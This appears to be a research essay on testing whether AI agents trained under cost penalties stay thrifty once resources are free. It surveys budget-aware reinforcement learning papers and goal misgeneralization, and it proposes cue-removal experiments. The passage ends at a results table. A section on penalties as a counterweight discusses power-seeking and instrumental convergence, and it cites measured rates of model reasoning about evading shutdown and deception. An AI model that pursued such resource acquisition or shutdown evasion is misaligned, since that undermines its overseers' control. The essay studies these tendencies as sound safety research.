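# Testing whether agents trained under cost penalties stay frugal when nothing is charged

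## Why thrift under a penalty has several explanations

An AI agent here means a language model that works on a task over many steps. At each step it writes some reasoning, takes an action such as searching the web or running code, reads the result, and decides whether to continue or answer. Every step uses resources such as tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), tool calls, computing time, and money. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make higher-scoring attempts more likely.

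Training often scores only the final answer, which does nothing to discourage waste. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) tracked a 7-billion-parameter model as it was trained this way on mathematics problems with access to a Python interpreter. Its average rose from 2.2 tool calls per problem to 6.8. They then continued the training with a deduction of 0.05 for every tool call in a correct answer and a larger batch of attempts at each problem for the algorithm to compare, and the average fell to 2.8.

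The second stage produced a penalty-trained agent, meaning one trained with a reward that falls as resource use rises or disappears when the agent passes a limit. Such an agent is thrifty while the penalty applies. The drop from 6.8 to 2.8 does not show whether it stays thrifty when calls carry no penalty, because several different changes inside the model could have produced the same drop.

### How a penalty enters the score

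In its simplest form the penalty is a subtraction:

return = R − λC

R is the reward for the task, here 1 for success and 0 for failure. C is the amount of the resource that the agent used, and λ (lambda) is the penalty per unit. *Translate-R1* (2026), which studies when a model should call a translation tool, includes this flat penalty among those it compares. Some designers add an allowance. In *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), a task that needs four calls has an allowance of six, and the penalty starts only above that.

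*CARE-PO* (2026) points out that subtracting a penalty for each call can make a failure with few calls score higher than a success with many. If success earns 1 and each call is penalized by 0.01, an agent that solves the task in 120 calls scores −0.20, while an agent that gives up at once scores 0. *CARE-PO* therefore multiplies the value of the result by an efficiency factor, so that a failure cannot outscore a success by using fewer calls.

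A limit works differently if exceeding it forfeits the reward. The return is R as long as C stays within some budget B, and 0 beyond it, so an extra call carries no penalty unless it pushes C over B.

A cutoff differs again because the environment prevents overspending by stopping the agent or refusing further calls. In *AdaTIR* (2026), an agent that has used up its calls is told that the budget is exceeded and that it should finish by reasoning alone, so it can still earn the reward. Designers can also combine a cutoff with a forfeit. *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) stopped a model's writing at a fixed number of tokens and gave zero to any attempt that had not reached an answer by then. A cutoff can also teach economy when the reward includes no penalty for resource use. *CUA-Gym* (2026) trained agents to operate computers under a fixed step budget, and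 their runs became 33–45% shorter at the same level of success. This was partly because the agents packed more actions into each step, so an agent may save the scarce resource by using more of another.

### Ten calls or thirty

Suppose that an agent succeeds on a research question 70% of the time with ten tool calls and 80% of the time with thirty. Each call carries a penalty of 0.01.

- Ten calls: 0.70 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.60
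- Thirty calls: 0.80 − 0.01 × 30 = 0.50

Training therefore favours ten calls. Another twenty calls would raise expected success by 0.10 but add 0.20 in penalties, so they would be worth making only if the penalty were below 0.005 per call. Zeng and colleagues derive the general rule that a call is worth making only if the gain in the chance of a correct answer, times the reward for a correct answer, exceeds the added penalty. With no penalty, the expected return is 0.70 for ten calls and 0.80 for thirty, so thirty becomes the better choice.

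After training, then, the agent makes ten calls. At least four explanations fit.

The agent may have acquired *stable frugality*, meaning that it limits its calls in every setting, including those where nobody charges for them and nothing suggests a charge, even though it could make more.

The agent's thrift may instead be *cue-conditioned economy*, meaning that it learned to economise when it observes features that usually accompanied the penalty during training. The obvious candidates are budget cues, such as a stated allowance, a running balance or a price list. The feature could equally be something the designers never considered, such as the layout of the prompt.

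Another possible explanation is *incapacity*: the agent makes ten calls because it doesn't know what to do with an eleventh. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, warn that uniform penalties and hard limits can suppress useful exploration on difficult questions. That could leave a gap in the agent's skills. An agent penalized for each call still completes some long attempts early in training and sees what they yield, whereas an agent cut off at twenty calls never finishes a thirty-call attempt. Incapacity is plausible because when Zavidnyi and colleagues forced a length-limited model to keep reasoning, the additional tokens barely improved its answers.

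The last explanation is *cost inference*, in which the agent works out what a call really costs and acts on that belief, however the evidence reaches it. Models can weigh costs this way in simple cases. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) gave a small reasoning model a puzzle with three boxes, one of which holds a prize. Each check inside a box shrinks the eventual reward by a stated factor, so the best policy is to guess as soon as one box is likely enough. The model played optimally in 94% of games when the prompt included the odds, and in 23% when it didn't.

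But training under a charge doesn't automatically produce that skill. In a file-reading task, Ding and colleagues varied the penalty for testing an assumption relative to the penalty for running code. The agent they trained on the discounted reward always tested before it first ran code, whichever carried the larger penalty. Agents that also received estimates of the odds did adjust to the penalties, so the rigid agent may have been unable to judge its chances rather than insensitive to the penalties.

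In training, all four explanations predict the same ten calls and the same return of 0.60. The algorithm adjusts the model based on its returns, so it can't select for one explanation over another, and researchers can't tell them apart from training scores alone. New questions with the same penalty and prompt format don't distinguish them either. It helps to test the model in an *uncharged environment*, where using resources doesn't lower a score, drain a balance or trigger a cutoff.

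| Explanation | Calls are free, but the old budget cue is still visible | Calls are free and no budget cue appears | Success rate if something pushes the agent to thirty calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable frugality | About ten calls | About ten calls | About 80% |
| Cue-conditioned economy | About ten calls | About thirty calls | About 80% |
| Incapacity | About ten calls | About ten calls | About 70% |
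| Cost inference | Ten if the agent believes the cue, thirty if it has good reason not to | Thirty if the agent believes that calls are free, ten if it assumes a cost | About 80% |

An agent that makes few tool calls may be stably frugal, or it may be unable to make good use of more. Telling these apart requires testing what the agent can do with more calls. Cost inference is harder to rule out. An agent told nothing about prices may still assume, usually correctly, that web searches cost somebody money, limit its calls for that reason, and so look stably frugal. An experimenter therefore needs to test the agent both with no mention of cost and with a credible statement that calls are free.

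Real agents also won't match these predictions neatly. An agent that makes eighteen calls when the budget cue disappears has presumably learned some mixture of the predicted behaviors.

An agent can also make few tool calls for reasons unrelated to a penalty. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) allowed an off-the-shelf model, with no penalty training, 100 searches per question, and it made about 14. It stopped when it judged that its answer was good enough or that it was stuck, without tracking how many searches remained. If the same model had been trained under a penalty, an observer might have credited the penalty for its low use. Testing the penalty's effect therefore requires a *matched control*, an agent trained on the same tasks and prompts with a reward that ignores cost. If the control makes as few calls as the penalized agent,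 the call count gives no evidence that the penalty taught the agent anything.

### The link to goal misgeneralization

Researchers call this problem *goal misgeneralization*. An agent's skills carry over to new situations, but it pursues a goal there that its designers did not intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first demonstrations. In one, a video-game agent was trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, so going right earned the same reward as getting the coin. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agent still ran right.

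Langosco and colleagues name two preconditions. Training must be varied enough to build robust skills, and some proxy must track the reward in training but stop tracking it later. Penalty training supplies such a proxy almost by construction. The reward is success minus a cost penalty, so "finish in about ten calls" matches it well while the penalty is 0.01 but not when the penalty is zero.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds the requirement that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. If it isn't, the paper classes the failure as one of capability, not goals. This requirement separates incapacity from the other explanations. The paper's provisional test of capability is whether a little prompting or fine-tuning brings the skill out quickly, compared with learning it from scratch. The paper also attributes goals based on behaviour,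 without assuming that the model represents a goal internally or desires to pursue it. Stable frugality likewise describes what the agent does across environments, whatever the mechanism.

The analogy is imperfect because everybody agrees that the game agent should have fetched the coin, whereas the right behaviour for a penalty-trained agent in an uncharged environment depends on what people want from it. Two people can therefore interpret the same experimental result in opposite ways. A user who wants the best answer and pays nothing for calls wants the agent to make thirty, and would see persistent thrift as the misgeneralization. A developer who used the penalty to instil restraint wants ten calls, and the training has failed for that purpose if the agent calls freely once the penalty is gone.

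### Restraint is not efficiency

Everything above assumes that the extra twenty calls in the example raise success by ten points. Without that gain, an agent would give up nothing by declining the calls, so its restraint would be little evidence of how it would behave if the calls were useful.

Useless extra calls are common. Chen and colleagues define *tool abuse* as a tendency to make redundant calls when an alternative would work as well or nearly as well, such as running Python to add one and one. Tools can also lower accuracy. Zeng and colleagues tested six leading commercial and open models on grade-school arithmetic problems that the models could already solve unaided, and found that average accuracy dropped from 93.2% to 86.4% when tools were available. An agent that doesn't use the tool in such cases is just making a sensible choice.

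Extra tool calls can also stop improving accuracy before the budget runs out. *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) measured how accuracy in answering questions from a database depends on the tool-call budget. Accuracy rose steeply between budgets of ten and thirty, then stayed flat up to fifty. On the larger of the two question sets, 118 of 258 questions exhausted a budget of ten before the agent chose to answer, and only 11 exhausted a budget of thirty. An agent that uses no more than thirty calls there when fifty are allowed has therefore not shown restraint, though one that stopped at ten on a question that needed more might have.

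The choice of control agent creates the same confusion. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) trained a chemistry agent with a reward that credited every correct call and never charged for unnecessary ones. The agent made 18.3 calls per question, while the reference solutions averaged 3.15. Half of its calls repeated a tool it had already used, and 97% of its attempts ran out of budget without an answer. A penalty-trained agent that makes three calls per question would make about fifteen fewer than this agent, but most of those fifteen were junk. Avoiding them saves money, but it is evidence only of efficiency. *ASTRA* (2026) found that the reward can push agents in either direction. A reward for covering more sub-tasks made interactions balloon until training collapsed, while a reward for sub-tasks solved per call made them shrink sharply.

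Zeng and colleagues' results for the 7-billion-parameter model illustrate how one agent can both drop wasted calls and sacrifice accuracy to make fewer calls. On grade-school problems, the second stage of training, which applied the charge, cut calls from 2.2 to 0.3 while accuracy stayed at about 92%, so nearly all of the calls had been unnecessary. On a 2024 competition exam, it cut calls from 4.5 to 2.3, and accuracy fell from 40.0% to 35.8%. That drop might be a true sacrifice, or it might be noise, since the exam has only thirty problems.

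So anyone testing for restraint has to measure and report what extra use would gain, by comparing the success rates at ten calls and at thirty for an agent that knows how to use thirty. Without that comparison, readers can't interpret a count of ten calls.

### Penalties as a counterweight

Interest in these distinctions comes partly from worries about AI safety. *Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources, options and freedom from interruption. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) proves conditions under which most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, and conjectures that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. It also states that its results do not prove that hypothetical superintelligent agents will seek power. *Will artificial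 agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds an important kernel of truth in the thesis, but argues that it will probably predict behaviour better where agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

If training on outcomes alone makes agents acquisitive, charging for resource use is a natural way to counter the habit, but it is unclear how strong the habit is. The rise from 2.2 to 6.8 calls in Zeng and colleagues' model is a mild example of outcome training increasing resource use. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) looked at broader signs of instrumental behaviour, tracking one 7-billion-parameter model through reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The share of responses with reasoning about evading shutdown, deception or similar behaviour was 25.0% after the model had learned from example answers, and 38.2% after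 further training on preferred and rejected answers. Reinforcement learning then began, and the share reached 46.1% early in that stage before falling to 11.8% in the final version. The study covers one model on a 76-item benchmark, its two judge models agreed only moderately, and none of its categories measures how much of a resource an agent takes. Still, the results give little support to the idea that outcome training steadily makes models more acquisitive.

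*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) lists two remedies for power-seeking close together: penalise models for it, or develop models that are "intrinsically averse" to it even when it would serve their goals. Whether a penalty produces anything like the aversion is the question of stable frugality over again, with higher stakes. (Tool calls are a modest stand-in for power, and an agent that is sparing with searches could be greedy about money or access.)

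The four explanations differ in when the agent's restraint would hold. Stable frugality would give a developer the counterweight that the penalty was meant to provide. With cue-conditioned economy, that counterweight would disappear wherever the agent sees no sign of a charge, which probably includes places where resources are available but unmetered. Incapacity lasts until somebody teaches the agent to use more, and further capability training is likely to do that. With cost inference, restraint lasts as long as the agent believes that taking the resource costs something, and a capable agent may correctly conclude that it doesn't.

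## Testing with budgets stated, unmentioned or declared absent

During training, a charge affects an agent through its score. Experimenters normally test the agent with its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) frozen, so the score no longer changes it. If they change only the penalty λ, setting it to zero in the scoring program, the agent behaves as before, apart from random variation, because it never sees its score. It sees only signs of a charge, such as a sentence granting it twenty calls, a balance that falls after each call, a price list or a refused request. Removing the charge at test time therefore means removing these signs, and the result can depend on which ones the experimenter removes and what the prompt contains instead.

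### Taking the signs apart

Budget experiments often give agents several cues about the budget at once. *R³-Bench* (2026), which tests how models divide one budget among easy and hard problems, gives agents the total, reports the used and remaining counts as they work, and blocks further actions when the budget runs out. Liu and colleagues' Budget Tracker module shows agents their remaining budget and, before the first round, recommends how to use their tools at different budget levels. If an agent used more after all these cues were removed, researchers could not tell whether it had been responding to the total, the remaining budget, the cutoff or the advice.

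A cleaner design varies the signs of a budget separately. To test a stated limit without a cutoff, the experimenter lets the agent overspend and records by how much. An agent can't detect an unstated cutoff until it is first refused, so the cutoff can affect only what the agent does after that. Giving the agent a price list without a limit tests whether it economises more on expensive tools than on cheap ones. Every run also needs a maximum length for practical reasons, but it should be well above what any of the agents would use. A lower maximum would shorten the longest runs, which are mostly the control's, and make the trained agent look less thrifty than it is.

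A budget statement, a balance, prices and a cutoff can each be present or absent, which makes sixteen combinations. Few laboratories would run them all, and three wordings provide most of the information.

| Wording | Example of the text | What the agent sees as it works |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | "You have 20 tool calls for this task." | Tool results and a falling balance |
| Silent | No mention of calls, costs or limits | Tool results only |
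| Free | "Tool calls cost nothing here, and there is no limit on them." | Tool results only |

When the prompt doesn't mention a budget, the agent may assume that searches cost somebody money or, if every training episode mentioned a budget, that one still applies. Telling the agent that searches are free removes the grounds for both assumptions, provided the agent believes it.

But the free wording mentions calls and limits, so it resembles the budget text from training and might trigger the economising that the agent learned there. It might also encourage the agent to make extra calls by drawing attention to them. The matched control should therefore receive all three wordings too, since encouragement ought to raise its number of calls as well.

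Suppose a trained agent makes 10 calls when the prompt states a budget. If it also makes 10 when no budget is mentioned, but 28 when told that calls are free, it was probably assuming a charge. If it makes 28 when no budget is mentioned and 10 when told that calls are free, merely mentioning calls probably leads it to make fewer. If it makes 10 in all three cases, it may be consistently frugal or unable to make more.

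An agent that makes 28 calls under both the silent and the free wordings could be economising in response to cues or because it infers that calls have a cost. A fourth prompt can help distinguish the two by keeping the old budget text and adding a credible notice that the budget no longer applies. An agent that acts on its beliefs about cost should then economise less, while one that reacts to the budget text should continue as before.

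### Retained saving

These comparisons need a common measure, because agents differ in how much they save to begin with. *Retained saving* is the saving that survives when the budget cue disappears, as a share of the saving with the cue:

retained saving = (control's calls − trained agent's calls, without the cue) ÷ (control's calls − trained agent's calls, with the cue)

Suppose a matched control makes 30 calls with or without the cue, while the penalty-trained agent makes 10 with it and 24 without it. The agent saves 20 calls with the cue and 6 without it, so its retained saving is 6 ÷ 20 = 0.3. A value of 1 would mean that the agent keeps the whole saving without the cue, and 0 would mean that it keeps none. A negative value would mean that the agent makes more calls than the control when the cue is absent.

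The silent and free wordings each give a separate ratio, and a gap between the two is evidence that the agent assumes a cost when nobody mentions one. When the saving with the cue is small, random variation in it can change the ratio widely. The ratio also leaves out success rates. An agent could retain 0.3 of its saving either by skipping redundant searches or by abandoning hard questions, so a report of the ratio should include the counts and success rates behind it.

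The control has to run in both conditions because a budget statement can change the behaviour of an agent that never trained under a penalty. It should also have read the same budget text in training. However, an agent that reads about budgets thousands of times and is never penalised for exceeding them will probably learn to ignore them, so its count with the cue may be higher than that of an agent new to the text. A second control, trained without any budget text, would show how much difference this makes.

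Researchers often have only the base model, as it was before their own training, for comparison. That is a weaker comparison, because training on the tasks changes resource use even when nothing is charged. For example, the tool use of Zeng and colleagues' mathematics model roughly tripled before any charge applied. The charged agent seems slightly more wasteful than the starting model, but it makes four fewer calls per problem than the model did after the uncharged stage. Even the uncharged stage isn't a proper match, because the charged agent also had more training. A matched control would have had the same extra training without the charge.

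### The precedent in animal learning

Psychologists faced a similar problem with rats. A rat trained to press a lever for food may press because it wants the food or because the sight of the lever now triggers pressing, and the two look alike during training. *Place vs. Response Learning* traces the standard test, called *outcome devaluation*, to Adams, Dickinson and others in the 1980s. The experimenter trains the rat and then lowers the value of the food, usually by pairing it with an injection of lithium chloride that makes the rat ill. Psychologists call the behaviour *goal-directed* if the rat then presses less, since this shows it was pressing to get the food, and a *habit* if it keeps pressing.

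*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* recounts Adams's finding that rats adjusted to the devaluation after moderate training but kept pressing the lever after much longer training. A similar experiment with language models would test copies of an agent saved at several points in its penalty training, since the agent may at first economise because of the cost and later do so regardless. This is only a hypothesis about models, and the effect isn't dependable even in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to induce habits experimentally.

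One of its procedures closely matches the situation of an agent that is being charged, because the participants were learning to avoid a penalty. They responded to signals to prevent electric shocks to either wrist. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told participants that no more shocks would come there. A goal-directed participant should stop responding to that wrist's signal and keep responding to the other. This procedure corresponds to the fourth prompt above, where the budget text remains but a notice cancels it, because the signals also stay the same. It has no equivalent of a prompt that leaves the budget unmentioned, which removes the signal and gives no information about whether the charge still applies. Text in a prompt is weaker evidence than a visibly unplugged wire, but an experimenter could make the notice more believable by adding a tool that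 lists the current prices and letting the agent check it.

Animal experimenters also withhold feedback during the test. In *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*, rats had free access to one of two foods for an hour, enough to make them tire of it. They then had ten minutes with both trained actions available, but neither produced food. If the actions had produced food, the rats could have learned during the test that one now led to something they didn't want, and the result would have mixed that new learning with what they already knew. For the same reason, *Devaluation and sequential decisions* compares people's first ten choices in the unrewarded test with their last ten in training.

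A model with frozen weights can still learn within an episode, because it can read everything that has happened so far. An agent that used to stop at ten calls might make an eleventh in the silent condition and see no warning. By the twentieth call it has read ten more results with no apparent penalty, and it may have concluded that calls aren't penalized. If it makes 24 calls in total, that number partly reflects what it learned during the test. An experimenter can withhold food when testing a rat, but can't withhold tool results from the agent, which needs them for the task. Early choices are less affected by this learning. Useful ones to measure include the plan the agent writes before acting, the number of calls in its first action, and whether it continues past its usual stopping point.

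An agent can attempt the same question under every wording without one attempt affecting the next, because each run can start from a fresh copy with no memory of earlier runs. This is harder with animals. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* tested each mouse with both the devalued and the still valued food, and had to vary the order so that one test wouldn't distort the other.

### Agents trained to follow a stated budget

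Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) include a matched control and many of the other elements of such a test in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. They wanted agents that succeed within whatever budget a user names, so an agent that spends according to the stated budget meets their goal.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters in two environments. In AppWorld, the agent carries out everyday digital requests by writing Python code that calls simulated apps, such as a music player or a payment service. In BabyAI, it moves through a small grid described only in text. The AppWorld budgets limited steps (blocks of code sent), API calls (requests to the apps) or generated tokens, and the BabyAI budgets limited turns. Each agent trained in one environment on one resource, with the budget drawn at random from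 six sizes. The prompt gave the total, and the environment reported the remainder after every turn. Agents could exceed the budget and continue in all but one of the training schemes, and also when the researchers measured how often agents kept to their budgets.

The control, which the paper calls GRPO-Std, had the same budget messages and training pipeline, but its reward depended only on task success. Lamb and colleagues based the AppWorld budgets on the control's resource use. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the step budgets ran from 10 to 29, spanning the 1st to 90th percentiles of the control's step use.

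They compared this control with ten rewards that depend on the budget. In the table below, R is 1 for success and 0 for failure, c is spending divided by the budget, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The penalty p rises during training when the agent overruns a given budget in more than 5% of attempts and falls when it overruns less often. The last column shows how far each reward's rate of success within budget fell below that of the best reward at each budget, averaged over all settings.

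| Reward | Return within the budget | Return beyond the budget | Average shortfall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | R | R − ½ min(c − 1, 1) − p | 2.92 |
| Gate | R | 0 | 3.33 |
| Linear-Cost | R − c/2 | R − min(c/2, 1) | 3.75 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | R | R + 1 − 2σ(2(c − 1)) | 3.82 |
| Sigmoid | R − σ(2(c − 1)) | R − σ(2(c − 1)) | 4.31 |
| Exp-Mag | R | R × e^(−2(c − 1)) | 4.32 |
| Gate-Neg | R | −1 | 6.00 |
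| Rate | R | R − p | 7.46 |
| Trunc | R | None: the environment stops the run | 7.56 |
| Linear-Mag | R | R − ½ min(c − 1, 1) | 14.01 |

Only Linear-Cost and Sigmoid lower the reward for use within the budget. An agent that solves a task with half its allowance earns 0.75 under Linear-Cost and the full 1 under Gate. The other eight rewards give an agent no direct reason to use less than its allowance, so they teach something closer to obeying a limit than to thrift. The two kinds of agent could behave quite differently when the prompt doesn't mention a budget. An agent trained with Linear-Cost was rewarded for using less at every budget size, and some of that tendency may persist. One trained with Gate has learned to fit its work to a stated budget and has never seen a prompt without one.

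The environment stops every Trunc training run at the limit, so all of them comply automatically. Lamb and colleagues point out that this compliance is not evidence that the agent has learned to stop by itself.

Stating a budget helped the untrained models little. With 36 steps allowed, more than any training budget, the 9-billion-parameter model completed 37% of AppWorld tasks within budget and the smaller one 19%. The control did better than the untrained models but still often exceeded the budget. Agents trained with the stronger budget-based rewards succeeded within budget more often than either, and more of their runs kept to the limit. Gate-Neg, which scores a failure within budget higher than a success beyond it, generally produced the agents that kept to the budget most often, though they succeeded somewhat less often.

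The agents trained on step and token budgets generally used more when the stated allowance was larger, most clearly on hard tasks. The control's use barely depended on the number in its prompt, as expected, since that number had never had consequences for it. The trained agents' response to the allowance counts against the idea that they had acquired a fixed level of use. It also counts against the idea that they were unable to use more within the tested range, particularly as their overall success tended to rise with use. With API-call budgets, however, the number of calls depended heavily on task difficulty and only a little on the allowance. Those agents may have been frugal regardless of the stated number, or the tasks may simply need a certain number of calls.

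Some of the saving came from *batching*, or putting several API calls into one block of code, which counts as one step however many calls it contains. The control made about one call per step at every budget. Agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual made about 1.9 when the budget was 10 steps and 1.5 to 1.6 when it was 32. They batched more when steps were scarce, but still batched considerably more than the control at 32 steps, which is above the training range. This difference from the control could be a lasting habit, or it could come from the prompt, which for every agent included a statement that making one call per step wastes budget. The averages include only runs that finished within budget, which may favour runs with a lot of batching.

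The estimated effect of budget training on batching also depends on the comparison. At 15 steps, the untrained model made 1.45 calls per step, the control 1.03 and the three budget-trained agents between 1.63 and 1.76. Budget training therefore added 0.2 to 0.3 calls per step relative to the untrained model and 0.6 to 0.7 relative to the matched control. The difference from the control is larger because training on task success alone had reduced batching.

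### How far the behaviour transferred

Lamb and colleagues also tested the agents on budgets they had not seen in training. The larger AppWorld model was given budgets of 4 to 36 steps, a range wider than in training at both ends, and the stronger rewards kept their advantage over the control. The advantage generally held on a harder set of AppWorld tasks with unfamiliar apps. On those tasks, the larger model's success within budget kept rising even when the prompt allowed more than 29 steps, the most it had seen in training, so it could make use of the extra steps.

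The furthest transfer was to ASTRA, a personal-assistant benchmark with tasks involving email, calendars and contacts (unrelated to the training study of the same name). The AppWorld agents attempted 3,116 scenarios without further training, with limits of 2 to 14 steps. The stronger agents generally beat the control again on success within budget and on compliance. The tasks and tools were new, but the agents still worked in Python and received the same step-budget text as in AppWorld. The result shows that the learned response to a familiar cue extends to unfamiliar tasks, but not how the agents respond when the cue is reworded or moved.

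The study also doesn't show what the agents do without a stated budget, because every evaluation states one. The prompts in its appendices give the total at the start and the remainder after each turn, with identical wording for all models and rewards. The additional experiments on random seeds, longer training and BabyAI spending also state the budget. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the parts of the prompt separately, so their results describe the combined effect of prompting and training. Retained saving is the saving without a stated budget divided by the saving with one, and the study measures only the second.

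The prompts tell agents with an API-call budget that thinking and plain code don't count against it, and tell agents with a token budget that the environment's replies don't count. Neither prompt exempts the budgeted resource itself, so these statements don't show how an agent would respond if its API calls or tokens stopped counting.

The missing conditions would need no new training. AppWorld's standard test set has 168 tasks, and Lamb and colleagues ran each one four times per budget, so a silent condition and a free condition would each add 672 runs per agent. Deleting the whole budget message would also remove its advice about batching, so one version of the silent prompt should keep that advice and drop only the allowance and the balance. The test would also need more than one agent per reward. When Lamb and colleagues repeated the Linear-Mag training with two other random seeds, success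 within budget varied by around ten percentage points at intermediate budgets, which is enough to obscure differences between single agents.

### Removing the balance but keeping the total

In *One Policy, Any Budget*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) withdrew part of the budget cue during training. They trained agents to answer questions with at most five searches of Wikipedia. In the first phase, the agent saw its used and remaining searches at every turn and was instructed to consider whether another search was worthwhile. In the second phase, they removed the running count and the instruction and gave the agent only its total allowance, which is also what it received at test time.

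A comparison agent had the aids throughout training and lost them only for the test. It did noticeably worse than the two-phase agent, especially on small budgets. Giving the aids back to the two-phase agent did not help. The comparison agent evidently depended on seeing the balance or the advice, and training without them had prevented that dependence in the two-phase agent. This is the closest result to a cue-removal test on a search budget, and it suggests that whether behaviour survives without a cue depends partly on whether the cue was ever withdrawn during training.

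It is weak evidence about frugality, though, because the comparison measured accuracy, which could drop if an agent wasted searches early or stopped too soon. The total allowance also remained in the prompt. A test with the budget unmentioned would remove that too. Zavidnyi and colleagues create this situation by training models under a length limit that no prompt mentions.

Sun and colleagues also have a nearly matched control, an agent trained in the same way but without the reward for saving searches. Its reward still penalized length, so it had some incentive to limit cost. For one set of questions that need several facts, the paper reports each agent's accuracy and its number of correct answers per search. Dividing the first by the second gives about 1.1 searches per question for the agent with the saving reward and 1.5 for the control. Accuracy was 37.5% and 34.8% respectively, so the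 control's additional searches had not made it more accurate. Only the control answered 77 of the questions correctly, and on 41 of those the agent with the saving reward had stopped before using all its permitted searches. That agent correctly answered 417 questions that the control missed. With a budget stated, then, nearly all of the saving came from greater efficiency. Whether the saving would have lasted without the stated total is unknown, and a difference of 0.4 searches would be too small a base for reliably calculating the fraction retained.

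### Does the agent register the budget at all?

An agent that behaves the same with and without a budget statement may have a stable disposition, or it may not have noticed the statement. Animal experimenters have a check for the equivalent problem. In *A thalamocortical circuit*, the rats could eat either food freely for ten minutes after the lever test. If they had eaten as much of the devalued food as of the other, the devaluation would have failed, and the lever test could not have shown whether they were pressing out of habit.

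Language models need such a check. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with a search engine and a calculator, without training them further. The models responded to cost information unevenly and sometimes counterproductively. They often broke explicit budgets, and they failed to keep track of implicit ones.

The simplest check is to change the stated budget. If it rises from 10 to 30 and the agent's use doesn't change on tasks where using more would help, an experimenter can't learn much about that agent by comparing stated and unmentioned budgets. Lamb and colleagues' step and token agents pass this check, but their control doesn't. That is expected of a control that has learned to ignore budgets, though an experimenter would still want to know that it can read the number.

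Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, measured whether an agent can estimate midway through a task how much more it will need and whether it can still finish. They call this more demanding ability budget awareness. They recorded five leading models working without a budget constraint. They then replayed each recording up to each turn, added a summary of what the agent had used so far, and asked the same model either to give a range for how much more it would need or to declare the task impossible. They asked in a separate replay because answering during the task would have used tokens.

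In all twenty combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated how much budget they still needed more often than they overestimated it. In runs that ended in failure, they still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Skill at the tasks correlated only weakly with skill at estimating (about 0.35).

Training improved these estimates unevenly. Lin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to make them for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Learning from examples raised its accuracy at judging feasibility from 25.5% to about 90%. Its ranges contained the true remaining cost 10.5% of the time before training and 47% after both learning from examples and reinforcement learning. In a simulated warehouse, that figure reached 78.5%. Estimators moved to a different task kept only 17–36% of their original score.

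These results matter for interpreting thrift because an agent can misjudge a budget that it has read correctly. An agent that expects to need three more calls but needs twelve may look unconcerned about its budget when it is only optimistic, and one that stops because it wrongly thinks a task is impossible will look frugal. When Lin and colleagues simulated ending each run at the agent's first declaration that the task was impossible, token use in failed runs fell by 28–64%, depending on the model, and the success rate fell by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. An agent that forecasts better can therefore use fewer resources without being more inclined to save them.

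An agent may register that six calls remain without being able to forecast whether six are enough. To check what it has registered under the stated, silent and free wordings, an experimenter needs to ask simpler questions, such as how many calls are left and how much will be charged for the next one. Asking during the run would add a budget cue to the silent condition. Lin and colleagues' replay method avoids this because a separate copy of the agent can read the same history and answer without affecting the original run.

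Replay could also measure early choices directly. The experimenter would record an agent's first nine calls on a task without showing it a balance, then continue from that point many times under each wording and count how often the agent stops. Every continuation would start with the same evidence about the task and no history of spending past the usual limit.

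## Models trained under a length limit and tested without it

Lamb and colleagues stated a budget in every test, whereas Zavidnyi and colleagues mentioned no limit in any prompt, either in training or at test. Their models answer each question in one go and use no tools, so the only resource they use is the tokens they write.

They trained three small open models, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma4-E2B and Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, on mathematics problems. Each training attempt was capped at 4,000 or 8,000 tokens for Qwen and 1,000 or 2,000 for the other two. An attempt earned 1 if it reached a correct answer within the cap, regardless of length, and 0 otherwise.

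The caps were tight for the base version of Qwen, which finished none of its answers within 4k tokens and only 5% within 8k on AIME, a competition exam for strong American high-school students. The researchers let each Qwen model write answers of up to about 64k tokens to the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 exams. They then calculated its score at smaller budgets by marking as wrong any answer it had not finished within the budget.

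The prompts look the same in training and at test, so the model cannot detect that the cap is gone until its answer runs past the old limit. One would therefore expect short answers at first. The model's behavior is harder to predict on problems that need more tokens than the cap allowed.

### Better within the cap, worse beyond it

The table gives Qwen's accuracy on AIME. The figures for the trained models are averages over three training runs.

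| Tokens allowed | Base model | Trained with a 4k cap | Trained with an 8k cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4k | 1.1% | 35.9% | 24.3% |
| 8k | 7.8% | 44.3% | 50.2% |
| 16k | 38.9% | 47.6% | 53.7% |
| 32k | 65.6% | 48.1% | 53.7% |
| 64k | 78.3% | 48.1% | 53.7% |
| Average tokens written when 64k are allowed | 27,320 | 4,970 | 6,220 |

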